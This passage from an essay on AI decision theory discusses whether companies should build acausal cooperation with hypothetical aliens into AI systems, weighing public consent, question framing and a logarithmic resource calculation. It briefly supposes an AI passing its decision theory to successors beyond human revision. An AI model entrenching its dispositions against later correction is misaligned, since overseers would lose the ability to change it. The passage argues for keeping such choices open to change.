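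Supporters of building in acausal cooperation can reply that training an AI to follow CDT is also a choice, even if a company makes it without noticing. If such an AI came to control a large part of humanity's resources and EDT was right, it would give up enormous gains on behalf of people who had never agreed to that either.

The reply shows that designers can't avoid responsibility by doing nothing. It doesn't show that they may build in whichever disposition they think best, because wrongly cooperating is harder to correct than wrongly declining to. If an AI keeps its resources, people can still give them away later, but they can't recover resources already spent on aliens. That is a reason to wait for public agreement before spending much. However, waiting can close off options too, since an AI may learn so much that it no longer has a reason to cooperate, or it may pass its decision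 theory on to its successors. So a company that wants to leave the decision to the public would also have to keep its AI's decision theory open to change in the meantime.

Asking the public would be difficult too, because answers can depend on how a question is presented. A few changes to the presentation of Newcomb's problem seem to have turned an 85% majority for one box into a 66% majority for two. A question about "giving away human resources to aliens" would probably get a different answer from one about "joining an agreement that benefits every civilization", and both descriptions are slanted. People would need time to hear the arguments, including that there may be nobody to cooperate with, before a company could treat their answer as consent.

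The public might only have to agree to give up a small share of humanity's resources. Suppose humanity controls a billion units of resources, and their value to aliens grows with the logarithm of the amount, as in one of Treutlein's cases. Then 1% of the resources would provide about 78% as much value to the aliens as all of the resources would. People who would never agree to an equal division might agree to 1%, much as many countries spend a small part of their budgets on foreign aid. If value to the aliens grew in proportion to resources instead, 1% would provide only 1% of the value, and the public would have to consider giving up much more.
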